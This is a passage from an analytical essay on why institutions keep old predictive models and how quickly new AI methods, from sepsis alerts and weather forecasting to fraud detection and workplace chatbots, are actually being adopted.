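American lenders must also give rejected applicants specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in *Circular 2022-03, Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that this duty applies even when a lender's algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that a lender could rely on the standard checklist only if the reasons it gave were specific and were the main ones. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, but the duty itself comes from the Act and the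 regulation.

With a scorecard, a lender can see at once where an applicant lost points. With boosted trees, it needs an additional method to estimate how much each input contributed to a refusal. Lenders often use Shapley values, which average an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. This makes a complex model more expensive to run, but not prohibitively so. Upstart uses a large number of inputs and lends under the same rules.

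Makers of medical devices face a higher barrier, because they generally cannot sell an AI device in the United States until the FDA has authorised it. Most get authorisation by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A significant change to the model can require a new application, although the FDA now lets makers seek approval in advance for a plan of changes.

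Epic's sepsis tool reached hospitals as part of their record software, without FDA authorisation. In 2026 a competitor, Bayesian Health, obtained FDA clearance for its own sepsis device, as STAT reported in *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Products that make much the same prediction can therefore face anything from strict regulation to almost none.

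### The cost of switching

In the 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described why machine learning systems are hard to change. The model is a small part of a production system. Most of the rest is software that collects data, checks it, converts it into the right form and passes the results on. Sculley and colleagues suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code" that connects the parts.

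They also warned that changing one input can alter the weight a model puts on all the others, and that other teams may be using a model's output without its owners' knowledge. For instance, a bank's marketing department might send offers to everyone with a credit score above 600. If the bank installs a better model whose scores run slightly higher, the department will start sending offers to the wrong people, and it may take months for anyone to work out why.

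Switching models takes work even when a supplier has already written the software. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, prepared to use the second version of Epic's tool. Before the group considered using it in patient care, staff matched each of the model's inputs to the equivalent entry in their own records, trained the model on about 250,000 past visits, and ran it in the background from March to August 2024 without showing its scores to clinicians.

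Many hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 healthcare organisations were using the first version in May 2025 and 78 were using the second. By August, 95 were using the second version and more than 100 were still on the first, three years after Epic released the replacement. The expense and disruption of switching probably explain part of the delay, though neither count includes the organisations' reasons. The disruption may be modest for some hospitals, since the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied kept the same clinical routine and changed only the model that triggered the alerts.

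A public agency with a fixed budget may find even a modest cost too high. Liu and colleagues recommend considering the *total cost of ownership*, which includes the staff, data and maintenance a model needs throughout its life. An agency could spend the same money on other changes to its programme.

AI may be making some of this work faster. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 code migrations, projects that change how existing software works throughout a large codebase. Three developers carried them out in a year, and a language model generated about three-quarters of the code changes. The developers estimated that using the model halved the total time.

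The invented example uses the same saving, but the reported figure is the developers' own estimate. It comes from a company with excellent tests and tools, and the task was narrower than replacing a model that decides who gets a loan. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the saving on software work could now be larger. Agents do much less to shorten other parts of a replacement. Mass General Brigham, for example, had to wait for real patients to arrive and, in some cases, fall ill before it could tell whether its new model worked.

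Suppose software accounts for only half of the lender's $4 million installation cost, and agents halve that part. The total falls to $3 million, or $0.6 million a year. The lender would still switch, but it would gain $0.1 million a year instead of $0.3 million. Paperwork may get cheaper too. The OCC used AI to help prepare its November framework, which a person then reviewed, edited and approved, and banks could produce much of their validation paperwork the same way.

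### When no better model exists

Sometimes an organisation keeps an old model because newer ones would not predict any better. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS, the risk scores used in American courts, with other models on the records of about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years about 65% of the time. A logistic regression that used only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, and a more flexible method with seven features did no better.

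The data came from a single county, and an arrest is an imperfect measure of crime. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute the survival of simple risk scores to a failure to adopt better technology. A court that replaced its two-feature regression with the more flexible method would pay for the change and gain no accuracy. Accuracy is also not a good reason to keep COMPAS, since a court could apparently get the same accuracy from the two-feature formula, though courts may have kept the commercial product for other reasons.

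Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They invited researchers to predict outcomes for several thousand American families when a child in each family was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The 160 teams that entered had almost 13,000 pieces of information about the families from earlier years and could use any method they liked.

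Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by *R*², where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a regression on four features that an expert had picked.

A better model may still be possible despite these results. In a follow-up study published in 2024, Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed some of the families and identified two sources of error. Some errors were irreducible because the earlier data contained no information about what mattered, such as a later death in the family or something the survey had never asked about. The rest was learning error, which occurs when a method misses patterns in the data, for instance because it has too few families to learn from. More families or a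 better algorithm could reduce learning error, but not irreducible error.

The gap between old and new methods on ordinary business data has recently narrowed. Most such data comes in tables, with a row for each customer and a column for each fact, and for years boosted trees usually beat neural networks on it. In January 2025, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature* by Noah Hollmann and colleagues, introduced a serious competitor to boosted trees.

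TabPFN is a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes and new cases without them, and it predicts the missing outcomes in a single pass, without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods after four hours of tuning.

*TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated comparison by Nick Erickson and colleagues, found that tabular foundation models did best on small datasets, while boosted trees remained strong competitors on practical problems. In November 2025 the company behind TabPFN released a version for tables of up to 50,000 rows. Boosted trees could well have remained the sensible choice then for a large bank, which may have millions of past loans, but a small lender with 5,000 loans had a better reason to switch.

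TabPFN also makes it easier to try something new, because one model can work on many different tables. If tabular foundation models keep improving on large datasets, it will be harder to justify keeping an old model on the grounds that nothing better exists, and there will have to be another reason for any that stay in use.

### Neglect and weak incentives

An organisation can compare the two sides of the replacement rule only if it knows how well its present model works, and many do not. In a national survey that Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025, 61% of American hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on local data. The rest had to rely mostly on the supplier's figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's prediction tools did worse in outside tests than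 the company had reported, which is a reason to distrust such figures.

People can also get used to a bad model. According to STAT, Epic's first sepsis tool sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals switched them off. Once staff ignore a model, its errors do less damage, and replacing it becomes less urgent. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool's recommendations of the best employment programme for each jobseeker. Such an agency would gain little from a more accurate model until it changed how its staff work.

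In other cases, a better model would benefit people outside the organisation that uses it. When a court's risk score wrongly marks a defendant as dangerous, the defendant may spend weeks in jail, but the error doesn't change the court's software budget. Meta, by contrast, earns more when its models better predict what people will click on, and it has rebuilt some of them from scratch. This difference in incentives may explain the contrast between platforms and courts at least as well as any difference in caution.

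Outsiders find it hard to tell whether an organisation keeps an old model because of neglect or switching costs. Some of the organisations that still had Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025 may have studied the new version and decided to wait, while others may never have discussed it.

### Which causes would slow general-purpose AI

Safety testing and regulation would slow general-purpose AI wherever it took over decisions from old narrow models. A lender that used a language model to approve loans would have to give specific reasons for each refusal, and a hospital that used one to detect sepsis would need to test it on its own patients. But most office work requires no such approval. A bank can let its lawyers use a language model to summarise contracts without changing how it decides on mortgages.

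Switching costs also apply to general-purpose AI, mainly when an organisation wants to connect a model to its records, payments or other systems. They matter far less when an employee opens a chatbot in a browser. Many uses of general-purpose AI have no old software to replace, because people previously did the task by hand. Even then, the organisation may still have to retrain staff and reorganise their work, as factory owners did with electricity.

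When an organisation keeps an old model because no better one exists, its choice should not count as evidence that general-purpose AI spreads slowly. A court might reasonably keep a regression because nothing predicts rearrest more accurately, and still adopt a language model for transcripts the following week.

Of the reasons for keeping an old model, neglect is the hardest to generalise to the spread of AI. An agency that has not looked at its risk score for 15 years may be equally slow to buy a language model, but its staff don't need to wait if they can use one on their own. A company that neglects the technology may also lose business to one that doesn't. Neglect is therefore likely to slow adoption most in public bodies and other organisations with few competitors, where the best evidence of old models also comes from.

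## Whether the survival of old models shows that new ones spread slowly

An organisation may keep an old model for reasons unrelated to how quickly it adopts new technology, for instance because nothing predicts better. The argument's second premise nevertheless treats the survival of old models as a sign that institutions adopt new methods slowly. Even if caution and cost explained every surviving model, a count of old systems would not measure how fast new ones are arriving.

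### Old systems and new arrivals

Economists call a quantity at one moment a *stock* and a quantity per month or year a *flow*. The predictive models that a country's courts, banks and hospitals use today are a stock, while the models they install and retire in a year are flows. Narayanan and Kapoor were describing a stock when they looked at about 50 applications and found mostly regressions, but the speed of diffusion depends on flows.

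In an invented example, a country starts with 1,000 systems, all old. Each year its institutions retire 5% of the remaining old systems, while the total number in use grows by 20%. Every system they add, including replacements, uses a new method.

| Year | Old systems still running | All systems in use | Old systems as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 950 | 1,200 | 79% |
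| 3 | 857 | 1,728 | 50% |
| 5 | 774 | 2,488 | 31% |

After five years, 77% of the old systems are still running, but they make up only 31% of all systems in use. A researcher who rechecked the original 1,000 would find little change, even though a random sample of all systems in use would show mostly new methods. The old systems' share after *t* years is (0.95/1.20)^*t*, which falls below half during the third year, although institutions take until the fourteenth year to retire half of the old systems.

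Now suppose the total grows by only 2% a year. After five years the country still has 774 old systems, but they make up 70% of the total. The number of old systems is the same in both cases because it depends only on how fast institutions retire them.

The Government Accountability Office reviewed the AI inventories of 11 US federal agencies. Between 2023 and 2024, the agencies' listed uses of non-generative AI rose from 539 to 828, but generative uses grew so much faster that the non-generative share of the total fell from 94% to 75%.

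For some questions, the stock of systems in use is the right measure. New software elsewhere in the courthouse makes no difference to a defendant whose bail depends on a 20-year-old risk score. Counting systems can also exaggerate change, since one old credit score may be used in more decisions than a hundred new tools. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that diffusion will stay slow in high-consequence tasks. The surviving models are relevant evidence for that prediction, but much weaker evidence about institutions' other tasks.

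### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is a useful test because one organisation, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), runs an old and a new system side by side and has published the dates. The old one, the Integrated Forecasting System, simulates the weather by dividing the atmosphere into a grid and using the laws of physics to calculate how conditions will change. It is an old production system with a newer alternative, though it is not strictly a narrow model because nobody trained it on past cases.

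The rival method uses a neural network instead of the equations. Engineers train the network on decades of past weather to predict conditions six hours ahead, then feed each prediction back in to get the next six hours, until the forecast covers several days.

Researchers pioneered this approach in 2018. In February 2022, *FourCastNet* (2022) described a network that matched the accuracy of ECMWF's simulation in short-range forecasts of large-scale conditions and produced a week's forecast in under two seconds. In November, *Pangu-Weather* (2022) described a model built by the Chinese company Huawei. According to *Improving Global Weather and Ocean Wave Forecast with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), it was the first model to beat ECMWF's high-resolution forecast in tests on past weather.

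ECMWF started a machine-learning project in the summer of 2023 and that October launched an experimental version of its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) (ECMWF, 2023). It made AIFS operational on 25 February 2025, with round-the-clock support, and reported that it beat physics-based models on many measures by up to 20% (ECMWF, 2025). In the University of Reading's *ECMWF AI forecasts become operational* (2025), Andrew Charlton-Perez described it as the first AI-based model to enter operations at a major weather centre. AIFS became operational 27 months after the paper on Pangu-Weather and three years after the paper on FourCastNet.

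As of December 2026, ECMWF, Europe's leading weather forecaster, still runs its physics-based system, for practical reasons rather than out of resistance to change. Its AI model works on a coarser grid, with points about 30 km apart instead of 9 km. When it introduced a set of 51 parallel AI forecasts in July 2025, ECMWF (2025) called the physics-based system indispensable for fine detail.

The new system also depends on the old one. Every forecast needs an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis, which ECMWF produces by combining millions of observations with a short physics-based forecast. Most machine-learned forecasts depend on such analyses for both training and starting conditions, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). In slides for its users, ECMWF (2026) said that AI systems able to work without the analysis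 were "not yet operationally proven".

This dependence can make upgrades awkward. In May 2026 ECMWF introduced a more accurate analysis, and its AI forecasts became significantly worse when they started from it. They recovered only after engineers retrained the model on the new analyses. ECMWF upgraded its AI and physics-based systems on the same day, and the new AI version did better than the physics-based one on waves and snow cover. ECMWF also stopped running the AI models that outside developers had built (ECMWF, 2026), so the first forecasting models it dropped were among the newest.

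AI may eventually replace the physics-based system. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), published in November, describes a prototype that forecasts directly from observations in real time, without the physics-based analysis. In December, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reported that an experimental AI model matched the older system's skill in forecasting two to six weeks ahead.

New methods are unusually easy to adopt in weather forecasting. Every forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days, so ECMWF could compare the two systems continuously, and it had a long archive to train on. A court that tries a new risk score must wait years to see who reoffends, and never learns what a jailed defendant would have done. ECMWF's decision also didn't oblige any national weather service to use the result, though Europe's flood-warning service has already added the AI forecast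 to its own. Still, the case shows that a public body with a great deal at stake can adopt a new method quickly and keep the old one for good reasons.

### Payment fraud

Payment companies have also deployed new models alongside old ones, although nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, announced its Payments Foundation Model in May 2025. According to Grant (2025), Stripe had trained it on billions of transactions. The model learns the patterns of normal payments much as a language model learns the patterns of text. WhiteSight, a firm of financial-technology analysts, reports that the model replaced a set of separate models that Stripe's engineers had built by hand, each tuned to a known fraud tactic.

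Stripe first tried the new model on card testing, in which criminals make many tiny purchases to find out which stolen cards still work. The older models caught 59% of these attacks on Stripe's largest customers, and the new one caught 97%. The technology news site The Stack gives the improvement as 64%, which appears to be the same result in relative terms. A detection rate does not show how many honest customers a system turns away, which a shop would also want to know. NVIDIA's *Why Financial Institutions Are Converging on Transaction Foundation Models* credits Stripe's models with cutting fraud rates by an average of 38%, but NVIDIA sells the hardware that such models run on.

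Visa's foundation model can instead work alongside the fraud models banks already have. It turns each transaction into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the payment in light of the cardholder's history, and banks can feed those numbers into their existing models as extra inputs. In *Large transaction models (LTMs)* (2026), Visa tells potential customers that the new models "don’t replace existing fraud strategies".

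Visa compared a trial version of a new model with one already in production that uses gradient-boosted trees. With both set to raise five false alarms for every real fraud, the new model caught more than five times as much fraud by value. Visa describes the result as illustrative and concedes that boosted trees are faster to deploy, easier to interpret and good with small amounts of data.

A bank that followed Visa's advice would keep its old fraud model but get some of the model's most useful inputs from a transformer. A survey that recorded only the technique that produces the final score would classify the system as gradient boosting and leave out the transformer.

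Mastercard is at an earlier stage. Flinter (2026), in *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model*, writes that the company maintains thousands of separate models for different markets, uses and customers. It plans to combine a new foundation model with its existing security models, and hopes eventually to need far fewer models. In Mastercard's tests, the new model was better at recognising rare but legitimate purchases, such as wedding rings, which often set off false alarms.

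These companies are not typical, because they have billions of transactions to learn from and a strong commercial interest in stopping fraud, while a county court has neither. They also took longer than the launch dates suggest if the time is measured from the invention of the method, as Narayanan and Kapoor's wording implies. The transformer dates from 2017, and both Stripe's model and ECMWF's, which is partly a transformer, went into operation in 2025. Eight years is slow by the standards of AI research, but well short of the "decades" in the original claim.

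### Doctors who don't wait for the hospital

Members of the AI Futures Project have a different objection. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative users of AI, but that the most aggressive users will determine how fast it spreads. They regard risk scores and sepsis alerts as relics of the 2010s, when AI seemed useful for few other things.

The older tools had to be adopted by institutions. Before a hospital could use a sepsis model, its medical director had to hold meetings, sign an expensive contract, hire people to connect the software and send doctors for training. Even the boldest hospital is fairly careful, so adoption was bound to be slow. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot only has to open it. Scott Alexander, a doctor and writer, reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues ask AI to check their treatment plans for problems.

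To show how common this is, the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The study was a poll by the news site Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. According to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024), it covered just over 100 doctors, all of whom had to be using general-purpose language models already. The poll therefore found that about three-quarters of these users relied on the models for clinical decisions, but it could not show what share of all doctors did.

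Broader surveys give lower numbers. In Verasight's *Physicians Survey*, 54% of 840 doctors used no AI in their practice and 21% used it to support clinical decisions. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* questioned 1,692 American doctors in January and early February. It found that 72% used at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (The association's headline figure of 81% also includes doctors who weren't sure which tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

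Neither category quite fits Alexander's habit of having a chatbot check a treatment plan. Some doctors who do this may have ticked "diagnosis", some "summaries", and some neither. Between 39% and 56% of the doctors must have ticked at least one of the two, depending on how much the groups overlapped. So the 76% was probably far too high for doctors in general when the AI Futures Project cited it, and the true figure may be lower even in 2026. The project's other statistics deserve the same check. For example, it reports that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, but that jump could depend heavily on who answered and what counted as use.

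The rest of the objection is better supported. Doctors told CNN that many of their colleagues use chatbots their hospitals have not authorised. In a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, 47% said their institution's process for making decisions about AI was still evolving, and only 8% said it was clear. The American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports an estimate by OpenEvidence, whose AI tool answers medical questions, that 40% of American doctors use the tool every day. This is the company's own figure, but adoption on anything like that scale would be very fast for medicine.

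Whether the boldest users set the pace depends on what happens to those who don't follow them. If a law firm can use AI to do the same work for less, its rivals have to follow or lose clients. But a court doesn't lose defendants to a faster court, so it can go decades without following other courts. The AI Futures Project accepts that there will be laggards, as with every technology, but thinks they matter less than the people with power over them. In its scenario, the users who matter most are politicians and their staff, the military and the AI laboratories.

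Narayanan and Kapoor's first answer is that informal use is often light. They cite a study of American adults in August 2024 in which 40% had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance, since an official could get the figures for a national tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. That is a fair point about single decisions, but it is less persuasive about productivity, which depends on how much of the working day changes.

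Their second answer is that high-consequence tasks have safety limits, often backed by regulation. A chatbot can advise a doctor but can't sign the prescription, and 97% of the doctors in the Sermo poll said they checked its answers at least to some extent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring the adoption of AI that assists people separately from that of AI that replaces them. By that standard, Alexander's chatbot has assisted with a decision but hasn't replaced anyone.

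But the safety limits they describe apply only to products that an institution or regulator has to approve. A hospital can spend two years testing a sepsis model while its doctors ask a chatbot about the same patients. If the chatbot is wrong and the doctor doesn't notice, the patient suffers whether or not the hospital adopted the chatbot. Slow approval therefore protects patients from faults in the tools that go through it, but does much less to protect them from bad advice that doctors get from a chatbot.

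### How far the evidence should move a belief

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor described their evidence as "consistent with" very strong safety-related speed limits in highly consequential tasks, and added that more empirical work would help. Evidence can be consistent with a theory but give it little support, just as wet pavement is consistent with a burst pipe but is also expected after rain.

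A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither hypothesis, and the further the ratio is above 1, the more the evidence favours the first.

To use the ratio, one starts with odds. Someone who thinks two hypotheses equally likely has odds of 1 to 1, and someone who gives the first an 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, then gives the new odds:

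odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Many institutions still use old models for consequential decisions. One hypothesis is that new AI methods take decades to spread through most kinds of work. Another is that they spread within a few years, except in regulated decisions such as bail, lending and medical treatment.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers here are illustrative. If new methods spread slowly everywhere, old models are almost certain to survive, with a probability of, say, 0.95. If new methods spread fast outside regulated decisions, old models are still quite likely to survive inside them, with a probability of, say, 0.80, because rules, switching costs and the lack of a better alternative would keep many in place.

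The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Someone who began with even odds on slow spread should now have odds of 1.19 to 1, which is a probability of 1.19/2.19, or about 54%, only four percentage points higher than before.

A reader who disagrees with the 0.80 can try other values. In the table the probability under slow spread stays at 0.95.

| Probability of surviving old models under fast spread | Likelihood ratio | New belief in slow spread, from 50% | New belief in slow spread, from 20% |
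|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% | 23% |
| 0.60 | 1.58 | 61% | 28% |
| 0.40 | 2.38 | 70% | 37% |
| 0.10 | 9.50 | 90% | 70% |

A large shift requires believing that old models would probably have disappeared if AI were spreading fast. That is reasonable if "fast" means fast everywhere, including courts and hospitals. The surviving risk scores are good evidence against the view that AI would take over bail decisions within a few years of each advance, and roughly the bottom row applies to someone who held it. But few people who expect rapid change expect it to come to the courts first.

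Narayanan and Kapoor's roughly 50 applications are weak pieces of evidence that are not independent of each other. If they were independent, multiplying together a ratio of 1.19 for each of the 47 applications on the original list would give more than 3,000, which would turn a 50% belief into near certainty. But many of them involve similar institutions working under similar rules, and all are predictions about people, which are often hard to improve. Once we know why one court kept its regression, learning that another did the same adds little.

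The same caution applies to the examples on the other side. ECMWF and Stripe are well known partly because they moved quickly, and there would probably be a few such cases even if most organisations were very slow. The examples refute the claim that old models survive only where new methods have not arrived, but they don't establish how fast the typical organisation moves.

Evidence about which models businesses are newly installing would be stronger than evidence that old ones survive, but hardly any surveys collect it. Suppose a survey of unregulated businesses found that most of the predictive models they installed last year were plain regressions, even where better methods were available. This result might have a probability of 0.70 if new methods spread slowly and 0.10 if they spread fast. That likelihood ratio of 7 would raise a 50% belief in slow spread to 88%.

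### What both camps expected

Old risk scores also come up in the dispute between the normal-technology view and the superintelligence view. They are even weaker evidence there, because both views predict that old scores will still be in use.

In the joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with three of the people behind *AI 2027* that AI would continue to spread through the economy in a "fairly gradual" way until strong AGI arrived. Industries would hand over tasks slowly, as they became convinced that AI was reliable enough and built the infrastructure and working practices to use it. All five thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world at the start of that year would probably still look much as it did when they were writing. This was a close judgement for the three from *AI 2027*, whose median estimates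 for strong AGI were 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland).

A county court still using a 2005 risk score in 2028 would be unsurprising under both the normal-technology view and the superintelligence view. If its probability is 0.95 under the first and 0.93 under the second, the likelihood ratio is 1.02, and observing such a court would raise a 50% belief in the normal-technology view to about 50.5%. Any other pair of similar probabilities would also give a ratio close to 1.

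The agreement went beyond politeness. In July 2025, Kapoor and Larsen had attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

The statement is compatible with the AI Futures Project's objection that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology, provided that individuals take up AI quickly while industries are slow to hand whole tasks over to it. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland added the qualification that AI might stop behaving like a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if it spent years at the level of top humans in most jobs but not all of them.

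Parts of the joint forecast already look too cautious. The group expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. A year after the forecast, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude, as Williams reported. Although a mathematician was involved, the result makes that expectation look doubtful. If AI can advance this quickly while courts keep their old formulas, the continued use of those formulas is a poor guide to how close strong AGI is.

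The two camps disagree about what would happen if AI fully automated AI research. In November 2025 they were still trying to develop measurements that could show in advance which camp was right.

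## How fast general-purpose AI is spreading

The third premise is that general-purpose AI will meet the same limits as the older models. Old risk scores test this only indirectly, whereas economists and pollsters now measure AI use directly, and AI companies' revenue shows how much customers will pay for it. AI is spreading faster than the personal computer did by some measures, but has barely changed the working day by others.

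### Electric motors in factories

In Paul David's account of electrification, productivity gains took nearly 40 years to arrive after Edison's first central generating station opened in 1882. Much of the delay came from the layout of factories.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, so each machine had to be within reach of a belt. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, so that owners could arrange the machines in the order the work required. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, firms in many industries had to find the best arrangement by experiment, and workers ended up with more autonomy than before.

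An office that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same drafts, approvals and meetings is much like the factory with one large motor. A McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026 offers some support for this comparison. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026* that the companies gaining most from AI had fundamentally redesigned their work around it instead of adding it to existing routines. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money.

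Adopting AI usually requires less upfront spending than electrifying a factory did. A factory owner had to buy motors, wire the premises and sometimes put up a new building, whereas most office workers already have everything they need to use a chatbot. AI can also do part of the reorganising, which electric motors could not. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one piece of software because coding agents let them build it themselves. However, AI models change every few months, which motors did not, so a company that redesigns its work around one model may soon have to do it again.

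ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and four years after its release corresponds to 1886 for electricity. One would expect small productivity gains at this point whether AI takes ten years or forty to transform offices.

### People and working hours

The 2025 essay's estimate that generative AI assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours came from an August 2024 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Narayanan and Kapoor put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI raises output by a quarter during the hours when people use it.

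Bick, Blandin and Deming had also found that generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while the personal computer took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that PCs were expensive and that the comparison ignored hours of use, so AI might really be spreading much more slowly. They are right about hours, but their objection about price is weaker, because AI's low price is one reason to expect it to spread faster than earlier technologies.

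Bick, Blandin and Deming have repeated the survey every quarter. Their current series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), starts at 44.6% of adults rather than 40%. The other figures in this table come from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026).

| Americans aged 18 to 64 | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 44.6% | 61.8% |
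| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours it assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The starting figure for assisted hours, 4.1%, is already above the range in the essay, so comparing the old 3.5% with the new 6.3% would exaggerate the growth.

The first two rows measure breadth, or how many people use AI. Dividing AI-assisted hours by the number of users gives a rough measure of intensity, or how much those people use it. If users work average hours, AI assisted each of them for about 5.8 hours of a 40-hour week in 2024 and 6.4 hours in 2026, a rise of about a tenth. The time each user saved was about two and a quarter hours a week in both periods.

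Nearly all the growth in saved time therefore came from new users. Workers using AI in 2026 reported saving no more time on average than those using it in 2024, even though the models had become far more capable. Early users may be saving more time than before, if newcomers save less and lower the average. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

These figures cover less than two years and fit exponential and linear growth equally well, so they do not show whether AI is spreading over years or decades. The share of assisted hours has grown by about 28% a year. If that rate continues, AI will assist with a quarter of American work hours by 2032 and half by late 2034. If the share instead keeps gaining 1.3 percentage points a year, it will reach a quarter in 2041 and half in about 2061.

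### Which tasks people use it for

A third measure is depth, or how many of the tasks in a job people use AI for. Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher asked nearly 14,000 workers about the ten most important tasks in their occupations. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes the workers' use of AI as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, workers use it for different things.

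The same survey contains some of the best direct evidence for the third premise. Researchers often rank jobs by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work AI could do. Based on exposure, 61% of medical secretaries would be expected to use AI, but only 16.8% do. Use also falls short of predictions for prescribing treatments and for checking that documents comply with rules. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter greatly in this work, as they do for the institutions that keep old predictive models.

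Common exposure measures instead underestimate AI use where workers can decide for themselves how to do the job. About 71% of special education teachers use AI, roughly double what those measures suggest. So the old limits apply to only part of what people do with general-purpose AI.

People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and Equitable Growth suggests that learning to use it in one area makes it easier to use in others. If so, use should rise above today's 6.4 hours a week as newcomers gain experience.

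The polling company Gallup asks about AI in general and counts as a user anyone who uses it at work at least a few times a year. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) puts the share at 50% of employees in February 2026, up from 46% a quarter earlier. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports 52% for the second quarter. Daily use is much less common but is also rising, from 13% in February to 16% in August, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

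Frequent AI users told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how much they collaborate (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). This is roughly what we would expect from the electricity comparison at an early stage, when individuals do their own tasks faster but their organisation stays the same.

### Businesses and profits

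Surveys of businesses give lower figures for AI adoption than surveys of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025 by the Census Bureau's measure, while about 41% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs by November. These figures can both be true. The business figure counts a corner shop as much as a bank with 50,000 employees, and most businesses are small. Managers also may not know that their staff use AI.

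By December 2026 the Census figure had reached 25.0%. The bureau had broadened its question in November 2025, so comparisons with earlier readings are unreliable. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that adoption was 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months before. Adoption was above 60% among computing and publishing firms, but its growth had slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees.

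McKinsey's adoption figure is much higher. Nearly nine in ten of its respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Over a third of the respondents whose organisations used AI worked for companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, which explains some of the difference. The share who said their organisations were scaling AI up, rather than experimenting or running pilots, rose from 38% to 44% in a year.

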